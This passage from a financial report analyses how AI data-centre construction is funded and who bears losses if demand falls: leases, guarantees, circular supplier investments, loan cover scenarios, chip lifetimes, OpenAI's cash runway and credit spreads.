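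The lenders' safety depends more on the customer than on the chips. Lending against a contract with Microsoft is a little like lending to Microsoft, while lending against a contract with an unprofitable developer is much riskier. CoreWeave got 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, according to the prospectus for its 2025 share sale. A neocloud like that has one very reliable customer, but its owners have a serious problem if that customer doesn't renew.

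Larger companies sometimes take on part of the risk. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.72 billion of computing capacity from a cloud provider over five years, but the amount can fall if the provider sells the capacity to other customers. Meta may therefore pay little if demand is strong, but if demand is weak it buys the unsold capacity, probably when it has less need for it.

Chipmakers can also protect lenders by guaranteeing the future value of chips used as collateral, according to EconoTimes's account of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report. Fan describes the practice as common. In the example, if the chipmaker had guaranteed that the chips would be worth 5, it would lose 2 and the lenders would lose nothing. But resale prices tend to fall when demand is weak, so the chipmaker would probably have to pay at a time when it was selling fewer new chips.

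Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, objects to lending "against collateral with a short clock" because the chips lose their value quickly. That is a good reason to doubt loans that depend on selling the chips, but it matters less when a creditworthy customer's payments will have repaid the loan before the chips are obsolete.

### A build-out that depends on OpenAI

Oracle has a different problem because it has to provide computing to OpenAI, whose finances are weaker than those of a company like Meta. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, an average of about $60 billion a year. Oracle needs buildings, power and chips before it can collect most of that money.

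Suppose an AI developer agrees to pay Oracle 10 a year under a contract of this kind. Oracle owes 4 in rent to a data-centre developer, which has borrowed to construct the building, and another 4 for chips, power and interest, so it expects to keep 2. Then the AI developer runs short of money and can pay only 6.

Oracle still owes 8, so it loses 2 a year instead of earning 2. Its shareholders take that loss first. The landlord still receives its 4, and the landlord's lenders may not be affected. If the shortfall became too large for Oracle to cover, Oracle's lenders could lose next, and then the landlord and its lenders.

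Oracle could try to rent the unused capacity to someone else. If it got 3 a year, it would return to a profit of 1. That would be realistic if the AI developer had lost its customers to a rival that also needed computing, but much harder if demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

A take-or-pay clause obliges a customer to pay even if it changes its mind, but it can't make a bankrupt customer pay. The clause is therefore worth much more when Meta signs it than when a developer with heavy commitments and uncertain revenue does. Oracle also has less room than Meta to absorb a loss.

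The chipmaker Nvidia has promised to cover part of this risk at a campus in Ohio, which SB Energy, an energy and data-centre developer, is building for OpenAI to lease. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia signed a guarantee in August 2026 for up to $105 billion. Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses payments and doesn't catch up. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases begin, and its cap declines over 20 years.

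If OpenAI failed, much of the loss on this campus could therefore fall on Nvidia's shareholders. Nvidia would also lose sales to a very large buyer of its chips, and its other customers might be cutting orders for the same reasons that OpenAI failed. Nvidia's guarantee is worth more to lenders if OpenAI fails because of its own mistakes than if the whole industry is in trouble.

The guarantee may also change who monitors OpenAI's conduct. A lender that relied on OpenAI's rent would have some reason to ask whether a serious accident with a model could bankrupt the company. Because Nvidia guarantees the rent, the lender has less reason to ask and Nvidia has more, but a guarantee doesn't by itself give Nvidia a say in how OpenAI tests its models.

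### When the supplier funds its customer

Nvidia has a commercial motive to support tenants that will fill buildings with its chips. Suppliers can also secure orders through circular financing. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) describes deals in which the customer commits to buying from its investors for several years.

In one such deal, announced in November 2025, Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia chips. Anthropic's suppliers could therefore provide as much as half the money for the purchase.

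Suppose Anthropic had used all $15 billion to pay Microsoft and then failed. Microsoft would have lost its stake and a customer, and would have had to find another use for the chips it owned. Nvidia would have lost up to $10 billion on its stake, but it would already have sold the chips. Neither company could have demanded its money back, because both had bought shares. A stake is a safer form of support than a large guarantee in one respect, because the investor has already paid everything it can lose.

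Anthropic's position has since improved a great deal. Its share-sale filing listed $122 billion of cash and short-term investments, about four times the Microsoft commitment, so it could pay for that computing without its suppliers' help. This makes the circular financing less of a concern, because such financing is most worrying when the customer has no other source of money.

Risk can build up when suppliers combine these methods. Fan notes that hyperscalers and chip designers often hold stakes in the same smaller companies whose debts they support. If a chipmaker owns part of a neocloud, guarantees the value of the neocloud's chips and expects further orders from it, the neocloud's failure costs the chipmaker money in all three ways.

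Lenders face a further danger if a borrower pledges the same property to more than one of them, as the BIS fears some may do. If chips worth 10 backed two loans of 8, the collateral would fall 6 short of the 16 owed, even if the chips kept their full value. Each lender might still believe that its own loan was well covered.

### Three trillion dollars of promises

Lichtenberg, citing the Federal Reserve's November report, writes that the seven large technology companies have more than $3 trillion of commitments. More than $1 trillion of that is for leases that haven't started, and more than $2 trillion is in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees.

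Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed the total from the seven companies' filings and arrived at $3.18 trillion.

| Type of promise | Amount | What the company loses if AI demand is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Rent on space it may not need |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Money spent on chips, power or computing it may not need |
| Guarantees and backstops for other companies | $115 billion | Up to the cap, if another company fails or an asset loses value |

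The guarantees come to only about 4% of the total. Alphabet's are the largest, at $51.4 billion, followed by Broadcom's at $29 billion and Meta's at $28 billion. The reconstruction leaves out Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came too late to be included. Adding the $105 billion maximum for this one contract nearly doubles the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total.

The other 93% still carries risk, because leases and purchase contracts also move losses between companies. When a hyperscaler signs a long lease, the developer can borrow against it. If the hyperscaler then doesn't need the building, it must still pay the rent, and its shareholders take a loss that would otherwise have reached the developer's lenders. Most of the $3 trillion consists of promises that would return losses to the large companies, as long as those companies can afford to honor them.

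The Fed warns that these figures are "not directly comparable" with debt. One reason is that they are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the total, but at 5% interest a company would need only about $12.5 billion today to cover the payments.

The company also gets something for most of these payments. If it has promised to buy chips for 10 and they turn out to be worth 4 to it, it loses 6, but the total includes the full 10. The total also includes both the rent and the guarantee for Hyperion, although Meta would owe the full guarantee only if the campus became worthless.

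However, a long lease may not bind the tenant for its full term. The Next Web reports the BIS's concern that leases on outsourced data centres often contain exit clauses. Hyperion's leases can last 20 years, but Meta has firmly committed to only the first four. The guarantee makes it expensive for Meta to leave, but a lender has much less protection if its tenant can leave without paying under such a guarantee.

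EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports a larger Bank of England estimate of slightly more than $4 trillion, which includes debt the companies have already issued as well as their leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Adding the seven companies' recorded debt of about $800 billion to the Fed's $3 trillion gives about $3.8 trillion, so the two estimates look fairly consistent.

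The Bank of England's and the Fed's figures don't cover the same companies. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The Fed leaves out SpaceX and includes the chip companies Broadcom and Nvidia, so some of the agreement between the figures may be a coincidence. Neither central bank predicts that anyone will lose trillions of dollars.

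### Who finally holds the debt

Outside investors hold the debt that a hyperscaler keeps off its balance sheet. The Fed found that the riskier slices of data-centre debt are held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (American investment funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses) and other private-debt vehicles. According to EconoTimes, the Fed also lists mutual funds, pension funds and banks among those that might bear losses in a downturn.

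The largest American banking groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data-centre developers, AI-related SPVs, private-credit vehicles and electricity utilities. That covers much more than loans to build data centres, so a bank could lose all the money it put into one failed campus without losing much of the total. The Fed describes the banking system as sound and tests large banks' exposures every year.

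Banks often lend to other lenders, such as private-credit funds. The BIS notes that they also provide funding lines to the vehicles that own data centres. Suppose a fund raises $6 from investors, borrows $4 from a bank, and holds $10 of data-centre loans. If the loans lose $3, the investors take the whole loss and the bank still gets its $4 back. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than $6.

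That is strong protection, but the bank could still become nervous and ask for its 4 back, even if it has lost nothing. The fund might then have to sell loans quickly or stop making new ones, and a developer that had nothing to do with the original losses could be unable to borrow.

How well an investor can bear a loss depends on how much of its money is in AI and how much it has borrowed. In the earlier example, lenders lost 3 out of 24, or 12.5%. A pension fund with 1% of its assets in that loan would lose about 0.13% of its assets, which its members would hardly notice. A life insurer with 8% of its assets in similar loans would lose 1%. If the insurer had 10 of capital for every 100 of assets, that loss would use up a tenth of its capital. A few more losses of that size might force it to sell other investments.

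Investors may also be unable to withdraw their money. Fan reports that business development companies have recently fallen in price, that funds are still limiting withdrawals, and that more money is leaving than coming in. The limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans at once, but they hurt savers who need their money.

Spreading losses works best when many investors each hold a small part, have borrowed little and can wait out a loss, and it works badly when the debt collects in funds and insurers that have borrowed heavily. Guarantees and long leases leave hyperscalers with the losses instead. Meta's shareholders can probably absorb the loss from a failed campus more easily than an insurer could, and they chose to invest in an AI company. But a general fall in demand could trigger many of these commitments in the same year, and Oracle is much less able than Meta to meet them.

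Losses are hardest to foresee in private deals, because outsiders can't see the terms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". An insurer might own some of Meta's bonds, part of the Hyperion debt and a loan to a neocloud that rents chips to Meta. All three investments depend on Meta, even though the borrowers look separate. If the insurer's investors can't see this overlap, they may treat every insurer with AI loans as dangerous. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that such opacity can worsen a sell-off, "as it is hard to know where risk resides."

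## Repayment dates, chip lifetimes and the pressure to earn early

A data centre that would eventually earn far more than it cost could still bankrupt its owner if loan payments fall due before enough customers are paying. Debt therefore makes the timing of AI revenue matter as well as the amount.

### Four periods that have to fit together

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Construction and grid connection | From about four months to seven years |
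| Useful life of AI chips | Five or six years in most large companies' accounts, two or three according to some critics |
| Maturity of the debt | 4.7 years on average for private loans to AI-related companies, up to several decades for hyperscalers' bonds |
| Time until revenue | For a cloud company with a signed customer, until the machines are running; for a developer, possibly years more before revenue covers costs |

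A company can build quickly if it finds a suitable building and supplies its own power. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI converted an empty factory in Memphis and had 100,000 chips running after 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines. A new campus that relies on the public grid usually takes much longer. Dominion Energy, the utility that supplies Northern Virginia's data centres, warned in the same year that a large new one might wait up to seven years for a connection. Meta announced the financing for Hyperion in October 2025, but its leases there don't begin until 2029.

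Chips can be ready before there is anywhere to run them. Broadcom, which is supplying OpenAI's first custom chip, expects land, power and building shells to determine when the chips go into use, according to Bao and Zhang in the Chinese-language *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*. In September 2026, most of the 6 gigawatts of capacity OpenAI had ordered from Oracle was still under development.

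Private lenders don't seem to give AI companies longer to repay than other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private loans to AI-related companies run for 4.7 years on average, compared with 4.8 years in other sectors. The AI figure includes loans to software companies, so the average length of loans for chips or buildings may be different. Hyperscalers can borrow for much longer. In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds with repayment dates ranging from 2030 to 2065.

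A cloud company with a signed customer starts earning when it switches the machines on, but the customer may take much longer to profit from the capacity. In July 2026, OpenAI projected that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

If a company takes out a 4.7-year loan and then spends two years on construction, it has only 2.7 years to earn revenue before the loan matures. Lenders can allow for this by releasing the money in stages, or by adding interest to the debt until the building opens. These arrangements work well if construction finishes on schedule.

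### A $10 billion loan, on time and late

Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion to buy chips, at 7% interest, and repays it in five equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is:

payment = loan × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) = 10 × 0.07 / (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) = $2.44 billion

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. In the first year, $0.70 billion of the payment is interest and the other $1.74 billion reduces the debt. Over five years the company pays $12.2 billion.

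Lenders measure a borrower's safety by its debt-service cover, which is the cash it earns in a year divided by the payments due that year. If the chips earn $3.0 billion a year after running costs and the annual payment is $2.44 billion, cover is 1.23. Cover below 1 means the chips don't earn enough to make the payment.

If rental prices fall by 20% and cash earnings fall in proportion, the chips earn $2.4 billion and cover drops to 0.98. The actual fall in earnings would probably be larger, because electricity and staff costs would not fall with rents. A company with $3.6 billion of rent and $0.6 billion of running costs would earn $2.28 billion after the same price fall, which gives cover of 0.93.

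At a cover of 0.98, the shortfall is only $39 million a year, which an owner with some savings could pay. But lenders often require cover to stay comfortably above 1. If this loan required at least 1.1, the company would break its terms once earnings fell by 11%, even though it could still make every payment.

Now suppose rents don't fall but the building opens six months late. The loan started when the company bought the chips, so the full $2.44 billion is due in the first year, when the chips earn only $1.5 billion, leaving the company $0.94 billion short. If it can borrow that at 7% and repay it over the remaining four years, its yearly payment rises to $2.72 billion and its cover in those years is 1.10. The chips would then fail to cover the payments if rents fell by more than 9%, compared with 19% without the delay.

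A company that paid cash for the same chips would face the same shocks but owe no debt payments. Its return is the annual rate it earns on its $10 billion, assuming the chips are worthless after five years.

| | Borrower's cover, first year | Borrower's cover, later years | Cash buyer's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1.23 | 1.23 | 15.2% |
| Rents 20% lower | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6.4% |
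| Six months late | 0.62 | 1.10 | 10.0% |
| Late, with rents 20% lower | 0.49 | 0.86 | 2.4% |

For the late openings, the table assumes the borrower can get the extra loan. In the last case the borrower probably couldn't, because no lender would expect the chips to earn enough to repay it.

The fall in rents costs both companies $3 billion over five years. The cash buyer could have earned more by lending its money at 7%, but it keeps the chips and benefits if rents recover. The borrower may have lost its chips to the lenders by then.

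The company's cover depends heavily on how much it borrows. If it had put in $3 billion of its own money and borrowed $7 billion, it would owe $1.71 billion a year. Its cover would start at 1.76 and still be 1.41 after the 20% fall. The interest rate matters less, but 7% is low for private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI-related borrowers pay 6.2 percentage points more than the benchmark rate, or about 10% if the benchmark were 4%. At 10%, the company would owe $2.64 billion a year on the $10 billion loan, and its cover would be 1.14.

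In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because a data-centre developer was behind schedule. The customer waiting for the capacity agreed to start and end its contract later, so CoreWeave still expected to receive the money eventually. A neocloud in that position needs its lenders to wait as well.

### Longer loans and longer leases

Spreading the repayments over more years makes each one smaller. Over ten years at 7%, the $10 billion loan costs $1.42 billion a year and cover rises to 2.1. But after five years the company still owes $5.8 billion, and the chips may be nearly worthless by then. A lender who relies on the chips as collateral has good reason to refuse those terms.

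A hyperscaler can get better terms because its lenders rely on the whole company. The issuer of an ordinary bond usually pays only interest until the bond matures. On $10 billion at 7%, the interest is $0.7 billion a year. Income from the chips in the example would cover that 4.3 times, or 3.4 times after the fall in rents. Long bonds therefore relieve most of the pressure to earn early. A company that sells a 40-year bond to buy chips that last five years will have to replace them seven times before it repays the bond, so its lenders depend on its business as a whole.

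Aldasoro and colleagues note that borrowing lets companies match repayment to the long economic life of data-centre assets. That works for buildings and power connections, which can last for decades, but less well for chips, which account for about two-thirds of the cost of a training campus.

A private loan can also require only interest until it matures, but the company would then owe the whole $10 billion after five years. If it hadn't saved for this, it would need to borrow again against old chips. An average maturity of 4.7 years can therefore mean steady repayments or a single very large one, and the single repayment is much more dangerous if lenders no longer want to fund AI by then.

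Owners can protect themselves by signing a customer for as long as the loan lasts, but they give up a lot of income to do so. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what customers pay each year for a megawatt of AI capacity:

| How long the customer commits | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Three to six months | About $40 million |
| Three years | Over $20 million |
| Five years | $9.7–18.7 million |

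Building that megawatt costs $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years, so the cheapest five-year contract may not cover construction. A company charging $40 million a year for it under short contracts would collect about as much in 20 months as it would in five years at $13.45 million a year, the average at the neocloud Nscale.

Data-centre owners earn more from short contracts if demand stays high, but an owner with heavy debt can't take that chance as easily as one without, because its lenders want to know who will be paying in year four. Indebted owners therefore offer AI developers much lower prices for long commitments. A developer that accepts has to make payments for five years whatever happens to its revenue, which is one way that debt creates deadlines for companies that haven't borrowed.

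### How long do chips keep earning?

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost in its accounts over the chip's expected useful life, a practice called depreciation. Assuming a longer life lowers the cost recorded each year and raises reported profit. Suppose $10 billion of chips earn $3.0 billion in cash a year. If the company assumes they last six years, depreciation is $1.67 billion a year and it reports a profit of $1.33 billion before interest and tax. If it assumes three years, depreciation is $3.33 billion and it reports a loss of $0.33 billion.

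Large technology companies lengthened their estimates of how long their servers would last before and during the AI boom. Microsoft in 2022 and Alphabet in 2023 raised theirs from four years to six. In January 2025 Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, but that same month Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. CoreWeave, which has much more at stake in the estimate, has used six years.

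The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that two or three years would be a more realistic lifetime for the chips. He estimated that the large companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. On this view, much of their reported profit comes from postponing costs.

Cash earnings are the same under either assumption, so changing the accounts wouldn't by itself make anyone miss a loan payment. The dispute matters to lenders because it is also about how much old chips will earn. A chip can work for six years and still not earn enough to repay a five-year loan. If the rents in the earlier example fell by 20% every year, the chips would earn $3.0 billion in the first year and $1.2 billion in the fifth. Over the five years they would earn $10.1 billion, which is $2.1 billion less than the loan payments,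 even though customers would still be renting them at the end of the loan.

Rents have sometimes fallen faster than that. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, rented for around $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage and for $2 to $3 in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once the company's next generation of chips was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", meaning the H100 and related chips.

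Customers have kept renting older chips. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all the company's A100s, a 2020 model, and that CoreWeave had re-rented H100s from one expired contract at 95% of the original price. Nvidia also argues that its older chips continue to earn rent, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA’s Older GPUs Still Earn Rent*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* reports that rents for the H100 and its successor, the H200, rose in the week to 28 November 2026. The B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 for $10.85, only 14% more.

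This is good evidence against a working life of two or three years. It is weaker evidence about what a lender could recover in a downturn, because customers were renting old chips during a shortage. Bao and Zhang report Huang's estimate that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. When new chips are plentiful, old ones are the first to sit idle, since they use more electricity for the same work. Resale prices would be more direct evidence of what lenders could recover, but there are few because owners rarely sell whole clusters.

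The shortage may be easing. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply late in 2026, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports brokers' accounts of AI start-ups that committed to too much capacity. Brokers see only part of the market, and a week of mixed prices doesn't show a collapse. If the excess lasts, it will be the first real test of what five-year-old AI chips can earn without a shortage.

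Owners can also make old chips worth more by getting more work out of them. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) describe how Microsoft researchers sorted customers' requests by length so that short ones didn't wait behind long ones, which roughly halved the number of chips needed to serve them. St. Amant and colleagues write that companies must get as much output as possible from their chips before the hardware becomes obsolete, because the price of AI output keeps falling. One indebted company could use such a method to survive a fall in rents, but if every company used it and demand didn't grow to match, about half the chips would sit idle and rents would fall further.

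### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI is the hardest test of whether revenue will arrive in time. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Annualised revenue is usually the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so it can rise or fall quickly. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure.

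OpenAI spends about twice what it earns. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies costs of $20.9 billion. In the second quarter, revenue was $6.7 billion and the loss was $10.1 billion. The loss fell from about 150% of revenue to 109%, but it grew in dollars because costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

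A separate report put the third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion because it included the shares that OpenAI gives its staff. Those shares reduce other shareholders' stakes but use no cash, so the lower figure is a better guide to how long OpenAI's money will last.

Estimates of OpenAI's future computing bill differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI told investors in February that it was aiming for about $600 billion by 2030. By July, it had raised its projection to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). Stan describes a presentation from the same month with a combined figure of $856 billion for computing and infrastructure. OpenAI could still change these plans.

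Signed contracts are harder to change. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that OpenAI would pay $614 billion by 2030 if it carried out all the contracts he could identify, with yearly payments peaking at $184 billion in 2031 (Yang 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, in Chinese). Most of the contracts last five to eight years, and OpenAI owes the fees gradually, as each piece of capacity opens.

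This schedule gives OpenAI some protection against construction delays. If a data centre opens six months late, OpenAI starts paying six months later, but interest keeps adding up for the company that borrowed to build it. A delay that helps OpenAI's cash position can therefore put the data centre's owner in financial danger, as in the loan example.

OpenAI can cover its spending for the next year or two. Forlini cites a source who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, though some of that may not be readily available cash. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. If all $130 billion is available, OpenAI would have about $90 billion left at the end of 2027.

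The timing looks tighter from 2028. If OpenAI still expects to use $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, it would use about $193 billion of that from 2028 to 2030, or $64 billion a year if it spends evenly. At that rate, the remaining $90 billion would run out during 2029, two years before its contract payments peak. OpenAI would have to raise more money by then even if everything went to plan.

OpenAI's plan depends on revenue tripling, from about $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. If annualised revenue starts 2027 at $50 billion and grows by the same amount each month, it would have to reach about $160 billion by the end of the year. If it stayed at $50 billion and costs didn't change, OpenAI would use up about $95 billion in 2027, nearly three-quarters of what it has. Costs would probably fall somewhat, because serving fewer customers takes less computing.

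OpenAI expects its revenue to reach $350 billion by 2030. At that level it could afford $184 billion of computing in 2031, although this would take more than half its revenue. That bill would be nearly four times its current revenue.

The two flat months after a model that disappointed some early testers show how much a single weak release can matter to a company that has budgeted for revenue to triple. They don't prove that growth has ended, though. OpenAI said that annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, and its total revenue for the quarter was almost three times its level a year earlier.

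OpenAI's deadlines seem to come mainly from its computing contracts and its need to raise new money, and only to a small extent from its own loans. A company funded entirely by shareholders would face the same payment dates if it had signed the same contracts. The case therefore supports the idea that fixed payments limit how long a developer can wait to earn revenue, but it doesn't show that the developer's own borrowing creates the pressure.

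### What a company can do when cash runs short

Aldasoro and colleagues note that private lenders can renegotiate more flexibly than banks or bondholders, and that most private-credit funds lock up their investors' money for around four to eight years, so they seldom have to sell loans in a hurry. This might help a neocloud refinance if its building is a few months late, but it would help less if rents had fallen permanently. OpenAI still has no credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive.

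Developers can try to renegotiate with their suppliers for lower or later payments. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic can't cancel most of its total, though it can leave its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It could cancel parts of another $218 billion. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how firmly it is bound.

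A large customer has some bargaining power whatever the contract requires. A supplier that has built several campuses for OpenAI may accept a smaller payment rather than sue a customer that can't pay. The supplier would then have to explain the lower income to its own lenders.

OpenAI could sell shares, though this has become harder. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) that the company wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion and still had trouble finding buyers. At the lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, raising $20 billion would give new investors less than 2% of the company, and at half that valuation about 3%. OpenAI can probably still raise money if it accepts a lower price, unless investors stop buying AI shares altogether.

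**OpenAI could cut its spending.** Its planned spending to 2030 exceeds Moerdler's estimate of its contracts by $136 billion on one measure and $242 billion on another. Some of the difference may be contracts he couldn't see, but OpenAI could cancel the rest without breaking a contract. It could also rent out computing capacity it doesn't need, as some start-ups are doing, though this brings in less money when many others are trying to do the same.

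To earn sooner, a developer can raise prices, find new sources of income or release products earlier. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a last resort, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). In August OpenAI said the advertisements were bringing in $1 billion a year, which was about 2% of its annualised revenue in November. Competition makes it hard to raise prices, and OpenAI cut its own aggressively to win customers.

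Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have the most slack because they have large incomes from other businesses, can sell bonds that last for decades, and can postpone projects they haven't yet committed to. Anthropic also has some slack, with a large cash reserve and an operating loss of only $567 million in the third quarter, though its fixed commitments are several times its cash.

Bao and Zhang report that Oracle expected to spend about $70 billion of cash on capex in its 2027 financial year and planned to raise about $40 billion from debt and new shares, so it depends on investors' willingness to fund it while it builds. CoreWeave spent $5.7 billion more than it brought in during one quarter of 2026, and relies on loans, customers' advance payments and share sales to continue. In EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026), Moerdler similarly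 expects little near-term trouble for the large cloud companies and more for specialists with expensive financing if computing stops being scarce.

An AI developer can refinance only if a lender agrees, renegotiate only if a supplier agrees, and sell shares only if investors will buy them. It can release a model early without anyone else's agreement, so early release is an obvious thing to try when they refuse.

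The immediate gain from an early release would be small, however. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 10%, releasing it two months early would bring in about $0.8 billion, roughly the amount of cash the company expects to use up in one week of 2027. That revenue alone gives OpenAI little reason to skip two months of testing. OpenAI might have a stronger reason just before a share sale, when a new model that restarts growth could help it raise $20 billion.

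## What bond prices and official scenarios say about losses

Lenders estimate their chance of losing money whenever they set an interest rate. In late November 2026, after weeks of falling AI share prices, American companies with good credit ratings could still borrow at less than one percentage point above the US government's rate. Central banks have separately tried to estimate the losses in bad scenarios. Bond prices and these scenarios both concern repayment, so harm from an AI system affects them only if it stops someone from paying.

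### What a credit spread pays for

A credit spread is the extra yearly interest a borrower pays above a comparable government bond or benchmark rate. It has to cover at least the lender's expected loss:

spread ≈ yearly probability of default × share of the loan lost

Suppose a neocloud has a 4% chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. To break even, they need a spread over government bonds of about 4% × 50%, or 2 percentage points. If one-year government bonds yield 4%, the exact spread is 2.12 points. A lender of 100 would then have a 96% chance of receiving the promised 106.12 and a 4% chance of receiving half of it, which averages 104, the same as the government bonds would return.

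Lenders want a spread that more than covers their expected losses. They charge for uncertainty because defaults tend to come together in bad years, when their other investments are also losing value. They also charge for illiquidity, because a private loan can be hard to sell quickly. If the neocloud paid a spread of 6 points, only 2 of them would cover expected losses.

On safe debt, these extra charges can make up nearly all of the spread. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, puts the average spread on American investment-grade bonds at just under 80 basis points (0.8 percentage points). If lenders lost 60% of what they were owed in each default, that spread would cover defaults by about 1.3% of companies a year. Over the past few decades, about 0.1% of investment-grade companies have defaulted in a typical year.

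Meta's borrowing in October 2025 gives a rough idea of how much extra investors charge for an unusual deal. Meta sold ordinary 40-year bonds at about 1.1 points above US government bonds. In the same month, the Hyperion venture sold bonds at about 2.25 points above them, for a yield of 6.58% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Repayment of both depends mainly on Meta, and their ratings are one step apart. On $27 billion, the extra yield comes to about $310 million a year. Some of that compensates investors for the chance that Meta's guarantee won't apply, but most of it is probably for holding a complicated bond that is harder to sell.

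### Do lenders and shareholders disagree about AI?

Aldasoro and colleagues found that private-credit funds charged AI-related companies an average spread of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for companies in other sectors. The difference was not statistically significant, even after they accounted for each loan's size, maturity and security and for the borrower's age and location. They concluded that lenders considered AI loans about as risky as other loans, while share prices implied extraordinary profits. In the researchers' view, either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the payoff.

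Both prices could be right, though, because lenders don't share in extraordinary profits. Suppose an AI company and another company each owe 100. Both have a 4% chance of ending up worth only 50, but the AI company also has a chance of enormous success.

| | Ordinary company | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Worth 150 | 96% | 76% |
| Worth 600 | None | 20% |
| Lenders' average loss | 2 | 2 |
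| Owners' average payoff | 48 | 138 |

Lenders should charge these companies the same spread, even though the AI company's shares are worth almost three times as much.

The BIS comparison also covers two different groups of companies. Many of the loans went to unlisted software businesses, while the high share prices belong mostly to giants such as Nvidia and Alphabet. Lenders could therefore be right about a mid-sized software company while shareholders are wrong about Nvidia, or the other way round.

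A better argument that lenders are charging too little is that many of their borrowers could default at the same time. A fund with 100 unrelated loans, each with a 4% chance of default, will lose a little in most years. If all 100 borrowers depend on the same few AI customers, the fund may lose nothing for many years and then lose half its money in one. The average loss is the same, but the risk is much greater, and lenders should charge more for it than an extra 0.1 points. How far this criticism applies to the BIS sample depends on how many of its borrowers share the same customers. Neoclouds probably do, but software companies are much less likely to.

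### Hyperscaler spreads in 2026

Investors began the year eager to lend. In February, Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds, according to *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (Ma, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, had already warned that the volume of new bonds would probably push up interest rates and spreads.

A company that sells a lot of bonds usually has to offer a new-issue discount, a price slightly below that of its existing bonds. If its old ten-year bonds yield 5.0% and it has to offer 5.1% on new ones, it pays an extra $25 million a year on a $25 billion sale. A large discount can mean that investors doubt the company, or that they already own as many of its bonds as they want.

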